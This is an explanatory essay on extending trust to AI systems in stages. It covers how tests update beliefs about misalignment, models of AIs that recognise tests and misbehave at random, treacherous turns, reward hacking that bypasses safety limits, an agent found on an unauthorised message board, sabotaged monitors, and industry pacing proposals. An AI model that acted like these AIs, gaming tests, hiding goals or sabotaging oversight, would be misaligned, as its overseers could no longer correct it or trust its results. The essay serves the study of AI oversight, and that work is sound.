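An AI can be at different levels of trust for different jobs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) ask when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision. An AI with slightly wrong priorities might be fine for sorting laboratory samples, where its priorities make little difference, but unfit to choose which patients get the first doses.

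The advice-only level is less safe than it looks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper about AI in company decisions, borrows the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. An AI that picks the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign every decision. If the AI screens 10,000 compounds and shows researchers three, it has already made most of the choice. The researchers could ask a second team to draw up its own shortlist, but that would take some of the time the AI saves.

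At the higher levels, an AI may pass work on to other AIs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that no AI should be able to give a helper more authority than it has. Otherwise an AI confined to one laboratory could ask an unconfined AI to do what it was not allowed to do itself. The paper also points out that an AI can change after people delegate to it, for example when its developer updates the model. The old version's record is then weaker evidence about the new one, and a cautious hospital would move the new version down a level until it had a record of its own.

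### What thirty passed tests prove

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned, and they test it in situations where it could cheat. A reliable AI passes each test 99% of the time, because it occasionally makes an honest mistake. A misaligned AI passes 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, a reliable AI has a 74% chance of passing 30 in a row (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times), and a misaligned one has a 4.2% chance. After 30 straight passes, the chance that the AI is misaligned is therefore

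*(0.2 × 0.042) / (0.2 × 0.042 + 0.8 × 0.74) ≈ 1.4%*

Each pass lowers the odds of misalignment by about 9%, but each failure multiplies them by ten, so one failure cancels about 24 passes. An AI that passed 30 tests and failed the next would be back at a 12.5% chance of being misaligned. This is a good reason to extend trust slowly and reduce it quickly, but not to discard an AI after a single failure, since about a quarter of reliable AIs would fail at least one of 30 tests.

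The result depends on the assumption that a misaligned AI fails more often. If it recognises the tests, it can also pass 99% of the time, and the chance of misalignment then stays at 20%. People usually won't know whether it could recognise them. The table shows how much that doubt matters:

| Chance that a misaligned AI would recognise the tests | Chance of misalignment after 30 passes | Lowest it can go, however many passes |
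|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | No limit |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If the AI had no way to tell that it was being tested, 97 passes would bring the chance of misalignment below 1 in 40,000, the highest chance of extinction people should accept in return for the treatment. But with even a 1% chance that it could tell, no number of passes brings the chance of misalignment below about 1 in 400, which is too high a risk to take with everyone's lives. So before anyone relies on a long record, they need to know whether the AI could recognize the tests.

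### Whether AIs can tell

Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than recent earlier Claude models did. A count of such remarks may underestimate how often models notice tests, because a model can notice one without saying so.

Checking whether models are aligned will probably get harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

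One partial remedy is to base estimates on real use. OpenAI used real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to predict how its successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would behave. It estimated that 99.9534% of the newer model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. This works for harassment because ordinary conversations give a model many opportunities to harass someone. But an AI very rarely has an opportunity to seize control of a laboratory in those conversations, so people could learn little from them about whether it would try.

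People can also ask an AI directly about its behavior. One claim in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* was that current AIs generally admit their mistakes when asked directly and don't strategically cover them up. A commenter agreed that they admit mistakes but was less sure that they don't strategically hide them. Asking takes little effort and may reveal a careless AI's mistakes, but an AI hiding its goals would have a strong reason to lie.

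### Tests that look exactly like the job

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what people could learn from an AI that couldn't tell tests from real tasks. In their model, the AI faces the same choice every time between doing the task as people want and doing what it would prefer. People erase its memory after each task, so it can't know whether it is in the first test, the tenth test or the real job. They run a fixed number of tests and use the AI only if it behaves well in all of them.

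People will never use a misaligned AI that always misbehaves, and one that always behaves well will be used but never achieve its goals. The AI can't choose to behave well in the tests and misbehave afterwards, because it can't distinguish the tests from real use. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random some of the time, which leaves some chance that the first occasion falls after the tests.

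Say the AI gets 0 if people don't use it, −1 if they use it and it behaves well, and R if they use it and it misbehaves. If it behaves well with probability γ each time and there are N tests, its average payoff is

*γ^N × [(1 − γ) × R − γ]*

The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the part in brackets is what it can then expect from the real job. The payoff is highest when

*γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)*

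Suppose R is 4, so that a chance to misbehave is worth four times what the AI loses by doing honest work. If people start with a 20% chance of misalignment and a reliable AI always passes, the results are:

| Tests | How often a misaligned AI behaves well | Its chance of passing them all | Chance of misalignment after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
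| 30 | 77% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

More tests make a misaligned AI more careful, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But they also give people more chances to catch it, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect is always larger. With enough tests, people would catch almost every misaligned AI.

They call this screening. Hidden tests also have a disciplining effect, because a misaligned AI that passes them still doesn't know when it has reached the real job, so it behaves well some of the time. With R at 4, it would behave well at most 80% of the time. In the treatment case, if people had capped the loss at 1 million lives, they would need good behaviour at least five times in six (83%), so they shouldn't knowingly use this AI. With R at 9, the limit would be 90%, and people could gain on average by using an AI they knew was misaligned.

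To get that much discipline, however, people would have to commit in advance to a rule and keep to it, which screening doesn't require. If they would gain from using the AI whatever it did in the tests, they would be tempted to use it anyway, and the AI would then have no reason to behave.

### How far the result can stretch

Chen and colleagues' screening result still holds if the AI notices hints about whether a task is real, as long as every hint also appears regularly in the tests. If an AI becomes suspicious when it sees patients' names, tests that contain such names can still catch it. But if the real job includes something that no test does, such as a live connection to a factory, the AI can behave perfectly in every test and misbehave only on the job.

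Erasing the AI's memory matters a great deal. People could instead let it remember everything and choose the number of tests at random, so that it doesn't know when testing will end. This also works in theory, but only if they can commit to following the random draw. Sometimes the draw would require them to use the AI at a point where a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. Sensible people would refuse, and once the AI can foresee that, people do no better with the tests than if they had relied on their original suspicion.

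The model also assumes that people can recognise bad behaviour in a test. Chen and colleagues give proving an important conjecture as an example of a task that meets this assumption, but think long-term planning may not. They leave out what happens after a failure. A misaligned AI might not mind getting caught if it expected the next AI to share its goals. They add that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories might be wrong if AI systems turn out to have welfare that matters.

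All these conditions would be hard to meet for a powerful AI. People who can't meet them may do better to limit what the AI can influence, as the doctors do in Fudenberg and Liang's model.

### Honest with stamps, dishonest with millions

A good record at the lower levels may not show that an AI is safe to trust at the higher ones. An employee who has never taken a stamp from the office may still steal a million dollars. Similarly, a misaligned AI has little to gain from sabotaging a list of compounds but perhaps a great deal from sabotaging the world's supply of a drug. If it is waiting for a worthwhile opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, it will behave well at the lower levels.

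Hidden tests would help only if they offered the same temptation as the real job. People could build a convincing imitation of a laboratory's computer system, but they could hardly imitate a whole country's drug supply, with millions of patients and suppliers who answer the phone. The AI might therefore not face a temptation of that size until it had the real job.

A good record can also fail to carry over to new work when the AI's goals are good. An AI that is good at suggesting compounds may respond badly when a supplier goes bankrupt. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results are a good guide to other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents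 working together. An AI would be given more responsibility in roughly that order, so people would have the weakest evidence about the jobs where mistakes do the most harm.

A record is therefore most useful at the level where the AI earned it. People can make each promotion small, so that the new job resembles the old one, and they can cap the possible loss before each promotion. A 1.4% chance of misalignment is below 1 in 6, the limit for the treatment when the loss is capped at 1 million lives, but far above 1 in 40,000, the limit when everyone's life is at risk. An AI with that record might reasonably run one laboratory, but the record does not justify letting it run anything that could threaten everyone.

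### Companies that set their own conditions

AI companies have adopted versions of staged trust called if-then commitments. If a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, is a well-known example.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admits that such commitments are often vague and come with little justification. He defends them as first attempts that companies can test and improve, because waiting for mature research on AI risk could take decades. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it answers the questions it has left open.

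That is a fair standard for a young field, but a company that is free to revise its conditions could relax them when its best model is about to fail. Outsiders can judge whether a revision improved the conditions or weakened them only if they can see the evidence the company had.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have about the same access as employees. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company uses its models. This could help when models recognize that they are being tested, because evaluators who can study a model's everyday work don't have to rely on tests alone.

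Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says it is discussing trials with non-profits that would pay for the work themselves, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.

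The worry about money has a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the model of Germany's TÜV inspection system, which began after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers.

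Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees who believed Balesni's account of the dismissals would have reason to tell evaluators less.

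### Limits tied to perplexity

In an essay on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers across the industry agree on a series of limits to how capable their models may become. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over a fixed sample of its own internal code. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and Free Press Journal, and converts them on the usual assumption that the logarithm is natural.

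| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects new ones |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row is his extrapolation, not the limit he wants.

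The proposal improves on two other approaches. A limit on perplexity would account for at least some of the gains from better algorithms, unlike MIRI's limit on training operations. Developers also couldn't pass the first limit just by showing that a model had behaved well. OpenAI says the criteria for passing it should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. An AI that recognised tests could still fool people with misleading explanations, so developers would have to provide evidence that the monitoring works on a model that is trying to defeat it.

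Perplexity has serious faults as a measure, and Pachocki himself lists several of them in passages quoted by Mint's *Explained*. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows how low the score can go, and near the bottom a small improvement may mean a large jump in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture what developers add after the first phase of training, including step-by-step reasoning.

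This last fault is the most damaging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he hasn't said how much weight each would get.

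Comparisons between companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, dividing the text into tokens in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic had not published an equivalent figure. Mowshowitz notes that the company had recently sold shares to the public and that securities law might make publishing one risky before 14 December.

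Much of the agreement still has to be written. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* says Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He did give an example of a milestone, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about verification, suggesting an international authority that could inspect systems above a capability threshold, require audits and restrict the systems' use.

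### Moving an AI back down

Extending trust in stages works only if people are willing to withdraw it. OpenAI did so twice in September 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame.

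These decisions show that a company can hold back, at least briefly, while its rivals continue. But they were narrow. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model from the public, and by November OpenAI's published scores included GPT-6.2 and an even better internal model. OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards, so the next pause may be harder to justify to its investors.

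A developer that moves an AI down to a lower stage will usually retrain it and test it again, but the AI may learn to pass the test without losing the fault. Business Today reports that more capable models can become better at manipulating the rewards used in training, even bypassing safety restrictions to get a higher score. After a failure, people should therefore use tests that played no part in the retraining and restart the AI's record from zero. In the earlier calculation, 30 passes on a test that the AI had learned to pass would be no stronger evidence than 30 passes by an AI that recognised the test.

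People must also be able to do the work themselves when they take it back. Researchers at Google DeepMind recommend that AI systems occasionally give people tasks the AI could have done, so that they keep the experience to step in, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. If the disease kept changing and the treatment needed a redesign every year, human researchers might do every third one and leave the rest to the AI. Their redesigns might be slower or slightly worse, and some patients might die as a result. But without the practice, moving the AI down could leave all the patients without a treatment.

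### Offering the AI a bargain

Chen and colleagues assume that people can't reward or punish the AI. Another proposal is to offer it something it wants in return for honest help. People might give it some computing time for its own purposes, or promise not to delete it, if it admits that its goals differ from theirs.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a misaligned AI values not being used at 0 and honest work at −1, so it would rather not be used than work honestly. A reward worth 2 to the AI would raise the value of honest work to 1, and the AI would then prefer honest work to not being used. Chen and colleagues show that people could get an AI with this preference to behave well every time if they can hide which tasks are tests.

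But the AI would have to believe the promise. If it thought there was only a 40% chance that people would keep it, the reward would be worth 0.8 to it, less than the 1 it gives up, and it would again prefer not to be used. It has good reason to doubt the promise, because it can't take a developer to court, and a developer that meant to keep its word might go bankrupt or be overruled by a government. Developers also routinely put AIs in invented situations to see what they will do, so an AI might mistake the offer for another test. Hidden tests work because the AI can't tell what is real, but it has to know an offer is real for a bargain to work. People who wanted to use both hidden tests and bargains would need a way of making offers that they never used in tests, however tempting that was.

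People would have to trust the AI as well. An AI that confesses to one hidden goal may be concealing another, and an AI that is paid for confessions may invent them. People could limit payment to help they can check, such as pointing out a flaw in a safety test that experts then confirm. They would also have to keep the payment too small for a misaligned AI to use it to gain power, which limits how well payment can encourage honesty in an AI that wants a great deal.

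## Accepting AI's help with AI research

People can switch off an AI they no longer trust, but if it has already helped to build its successor, the successor may have inherited its faults. Suppose the AI in the treatment case offers to help its developer train a better AI for drug research. A fault in one drug would harm the patients who took it, whereas a fault in the new AI could affect every drug it designed and every later system it helped to build.

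The same kind of help may also make later systems safe, if AI can do safety research faster than people can. A developer that refused it would avoid passing the AI's faults on to its next system, but might have too few researchers to make that system safe.

### A fault that outlives the AI

An AI that helps with AI research might write a new model's training code, produce examples for the model to learn from, grade its answers or design its safety tests. A misaligned AI could use any of these jobs to influence the new model, for example by giving slightly higher marks to answers that suited its own goals. A well-meaning AI could also pass on a fault by accident.

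Suppose people have an even chance of finding a particular fault each time they test a new generation of AI. If the tests are independent, the fault has only about a 3% chance of getting through five generations unnoticed. But if the first AI designed the tests and they share a blind spot, the chance is still 50%.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one, could make this worse by happening very fast. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, thinks only a few dozen top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances, whereas a company with AI as good as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. People would then have much less time to examine each generation of AI, just when the most extreme risks were appearing.

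### How much of this help Anthropic already accepts

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year, though this extends a recent trend a long way.

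The table lists this index alongside other measures. The two figures on code come from Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% |
| Code that engineers ship per quarter, compared with before 2025 | 8 times as much |
| AI research that Claude leads | 26% |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times as high |
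| Speed at which Anthropic's models are improving, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast |

As with ordinary software, a large increase in individual output has led to a much smaller increase in the final result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Staff answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

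The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

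METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of double, so refusing that help would cut its present speed by two-fifths.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern about other developers is a reasonable excuse for withholding research secrets from the public, but governments must also rely on METR's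 judgement unless they demand the full report.

Companies other than Anthropic are also accepting this help. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Whether the speed-up will last

Doubling the speed of progress once is very different from doubling it repeatedly. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

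There are several reasons to doubt that it will. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, though its models may also be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at the rest of research. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

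Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers began building models that reason step by step. A new method like that can speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. A later Epoch estimate, using data to September 2026, put the rise in the best public score at 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same as Epoch's earlier figure of 15. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying rate hasn't changed. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

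There is therefore fairly good evidence of a speed-up inside Anthropic, but only weak evidence that it will keep compounding. Some academics are more dismissive. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company will cross if even a single doubling takes progress to twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, but Cotra thinks it already has. In August the company had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two, and that METR calculated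 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

### Amodei's fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published a proposal for slowing this process. He calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, dangerous and ill-advised. He says present models can't do it but may soon be able to.

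Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, but the wait doesn't apply to safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading American developer to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If an AI took six months to build its successor, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, any number of generations could in theory fit into 12 months. But if every new model had to wait 60 days before helping with the next, a chain of models that each helped build their successor could have at most about six links in a year, or about 26 with a 14-day wait. The wait makes little difference while each generation takes many months, but it matters more as the process gets faster.

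Development may already be getting that fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. At that pace, a 60-day wait could keep a model out of capability research until its successor had finished training.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The 14-day rule restricts what a finished model may do, whereas this delay postpones the model itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

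Amodei still opposes a full pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. Someone who doubted the third reason could accept the other two and still think that 14 days was nowhere near enough.

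### What a wait can reveal

Two weeks of testing is long enough to find faults that appear often in short tasks, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. Anthropic's earlier review found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 test runs. If a new model misbehaved at that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 5,000 runs a day for 14 days, or about 1,200 a day for 60 days.

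More runs won't help if the fault appears only after a model has worked for weeks, or when many copies work together. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have more of these problems, including ones with swarms and memory, and suggests a legal minimum testing period that starts at ten days and might rise to 90. Even a long testing period would not expose a model that recognised the tests and behaved well until they ended.

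People also need time to understand what they find. OpenAI began stopping its tests about seven weeks after a team there first saw an agent on an unauthorised message board. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then. A 60-day wait would have been long enough, but it would have helped only if the people who saw the warning had told whoever was deciding what the model could do next.

Anthropic describes the wait as a period of time, with no test the model must pass at the end. Business Standard points out that developers have no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Anthropic could make the rule more useful by publishing in advance which results would extend the wait.

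### Too short, and hard to check

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the rule would have the same weakness under other assumptions, because it doesn't stop researchers from using older models.

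Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85, but the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Two weeks for each would total 12 weeks.

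Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact model, and could use that model only for safety testing until the wait had passed. The auditor could then at least confirm when the wait began.

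Other critics distrust the request for a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei gives no thought to who would control the regulators, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. The law would also bind only American developers, and Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would use up at least a third of that lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

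### Whether safety work can be exempt

The exemption works only if people can separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. Some tasks are easy to classify. Finding a way to train a larger model with the same chips is capability research, and checking whether a monitor detects password theft is safety research.

Many other research projects can make AI both safer and more useful. Stopping a model from cheating on its tests makes it safer, but the model may also become more useful by learning to do the tasks properly. A tool that shows why a model made a dangerous decision could also show why it failed at mathematics. Anthropic decides which of its projects count as safety work, and a company competing with other developers has an incentive to apply that label to work that makes its models more useful.

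Even if everyone agreed on what counts as safety work, exempting it makes sense only if the worry is speed. If people doubt the new model's goals, safety research may be the worst job to give it first. Developers would probably notice if the model sabotaged capability research, because its successor would be weaker, but a sabotaged monitor could have a gap that nobody noticed until a later model used it. During the wait, Anthropic could give most safety research to an older model with a longer record and use the new one only for tasks where people can confirm every result.

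### The case for using AI on alignment

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for accepting AI's help with alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Human researchers are few and slow, and if AI progress accelerates, they may not finish the work in time. AIs as good as the best human researchers could do far more of it, because developers could run many copies at high speed. These AIs would not need to be superintelligent, so people would have a better chance of checking their work and preventing them from doing harm.

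Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which people can judge by running experiments, from conceptual research, where they mostly have to judge arguments. He thinks the empirical part is easier to hand over to AIs safely, and that progress there could give people better ways to check the conceptual part. He also says the plan could fail if the AIs sabotage the work, if people reward research that only looks good, or if companies don't leave enough time for it.

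There is some evidence that AI can do the empirical part. In a study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. People can judge this kind of work when they already know about a failure and can count how often it occurs before and after the repair. But the count might fall because the model has learned to pass the test. Success with known failures is also weak evidence that an AI would find, or report, a failure nobody had noticed.

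Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people can't trust an unaligned system with the work that matters most. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people can't tell from inspecting a very advanced AI's output whether acting on it will turn out well. He also thinks no output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. On this view, an AI weak enough to be safe can't solve the problem, and people would have to align an AI that could solve it before relying on its solution.

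### How much of the work people can check

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much of the necessary work people can check. Researchers can check some of it by planting known faults. If an AI builds a monitor, for example, they can hide 100 examples of sabotage in a set of records and count how many the monitor finds. If it finds 95, they have good reason to use it against similar sabotage. But they can't run this kind of test on an argument that a future superintelligence will keep its goals after becoming far more powerful, because no such system exists yet.

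Suppose AI makes the part that people can check ten times faster, including the time they spend checking, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If 80% of alignment research is checkable, the whole job takes 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. If only half is checkable, it is about 1.8 times faster. If capability research speeds up by a factor of two, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, alignment research would speed up more than capability research in the first case and less in the second. The two would speed up equally if about 56% of alignment research were checkable. Nobody has measured the real share, and if the part that people can't check is also the part that keeps a superintelligence safe, that work would still go at its usual speed, however fast the average.

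Checking may also take longer than the research, as it did with Claude's attack on the weakened AES cipher. A company in that position would soon have more alignment research than its staff could check. It could slow the AI down or have another AI do the checking, but two AIs from the same developer might share the fault that people were looking for.

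## Whether to hand decisions to an AI that decides better

Suppose researchers manage to check the AI in the treatment case and find no hidden goals. Its drug works, and it stays within its limits for ten years. It also chooses treatments for patients better than doctors do. People could keep taking its advice but make the final choice themselves, or they could let it decide. No AI has such a record today. If one did, people who still refused to let it decide would need a reason other than the fear that it was plotting against them.

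### Lives lost by keeping the decision

The argument for a handover starts with the harm people cause by making worse decisions. Suppose doctors choose treatments for a million seriously ill patients a year and 30,000 of them die, whereas only 20,000 would die if the AI chose. Keeping the decision with doctors would then cause 10,000 extra deaths a year. This loss continues for as long as the AI remains better, unlike the loss in the treatment case, which ends after two years when human researchers catch up.

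Supporters often cite driverless cars. They say that once statistics show the cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*).

Accident statistics can miss a rare fault that affects every car at once. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars would normally kill 10,000. A 1% yearly chance of a shared fault that killed 3 million people would, on average, cancel the whole benefit, but there would be about a 90% chance that it didn't happen in the first ten years. People would therefore need to look for shared faults as well as count accidents.

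Passengers in a driverless car still choose where to go, but some people would hand over that kind of choice too if the AI were good enough. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI with godlike intelligence and benevolence. Alexander thinks people should ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Zhou, who regards Alexander as a role model, recoils from the idea. The example assumes that the AI is benevolent and doesn't address how anyone could know that before handing over the universe.

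### What Amodei has said, and what others say about Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken for years about fields in which people might leave decisions to AI. The first four statements below come from Mills's article and the last from NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

| Subject | Date | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| Life-critical decisions | February 2026 | "we really want to turn it over" to AI |
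| Weapons | February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first |
| Research | November 2024 | AI systems could lead research groups and give orders to people |
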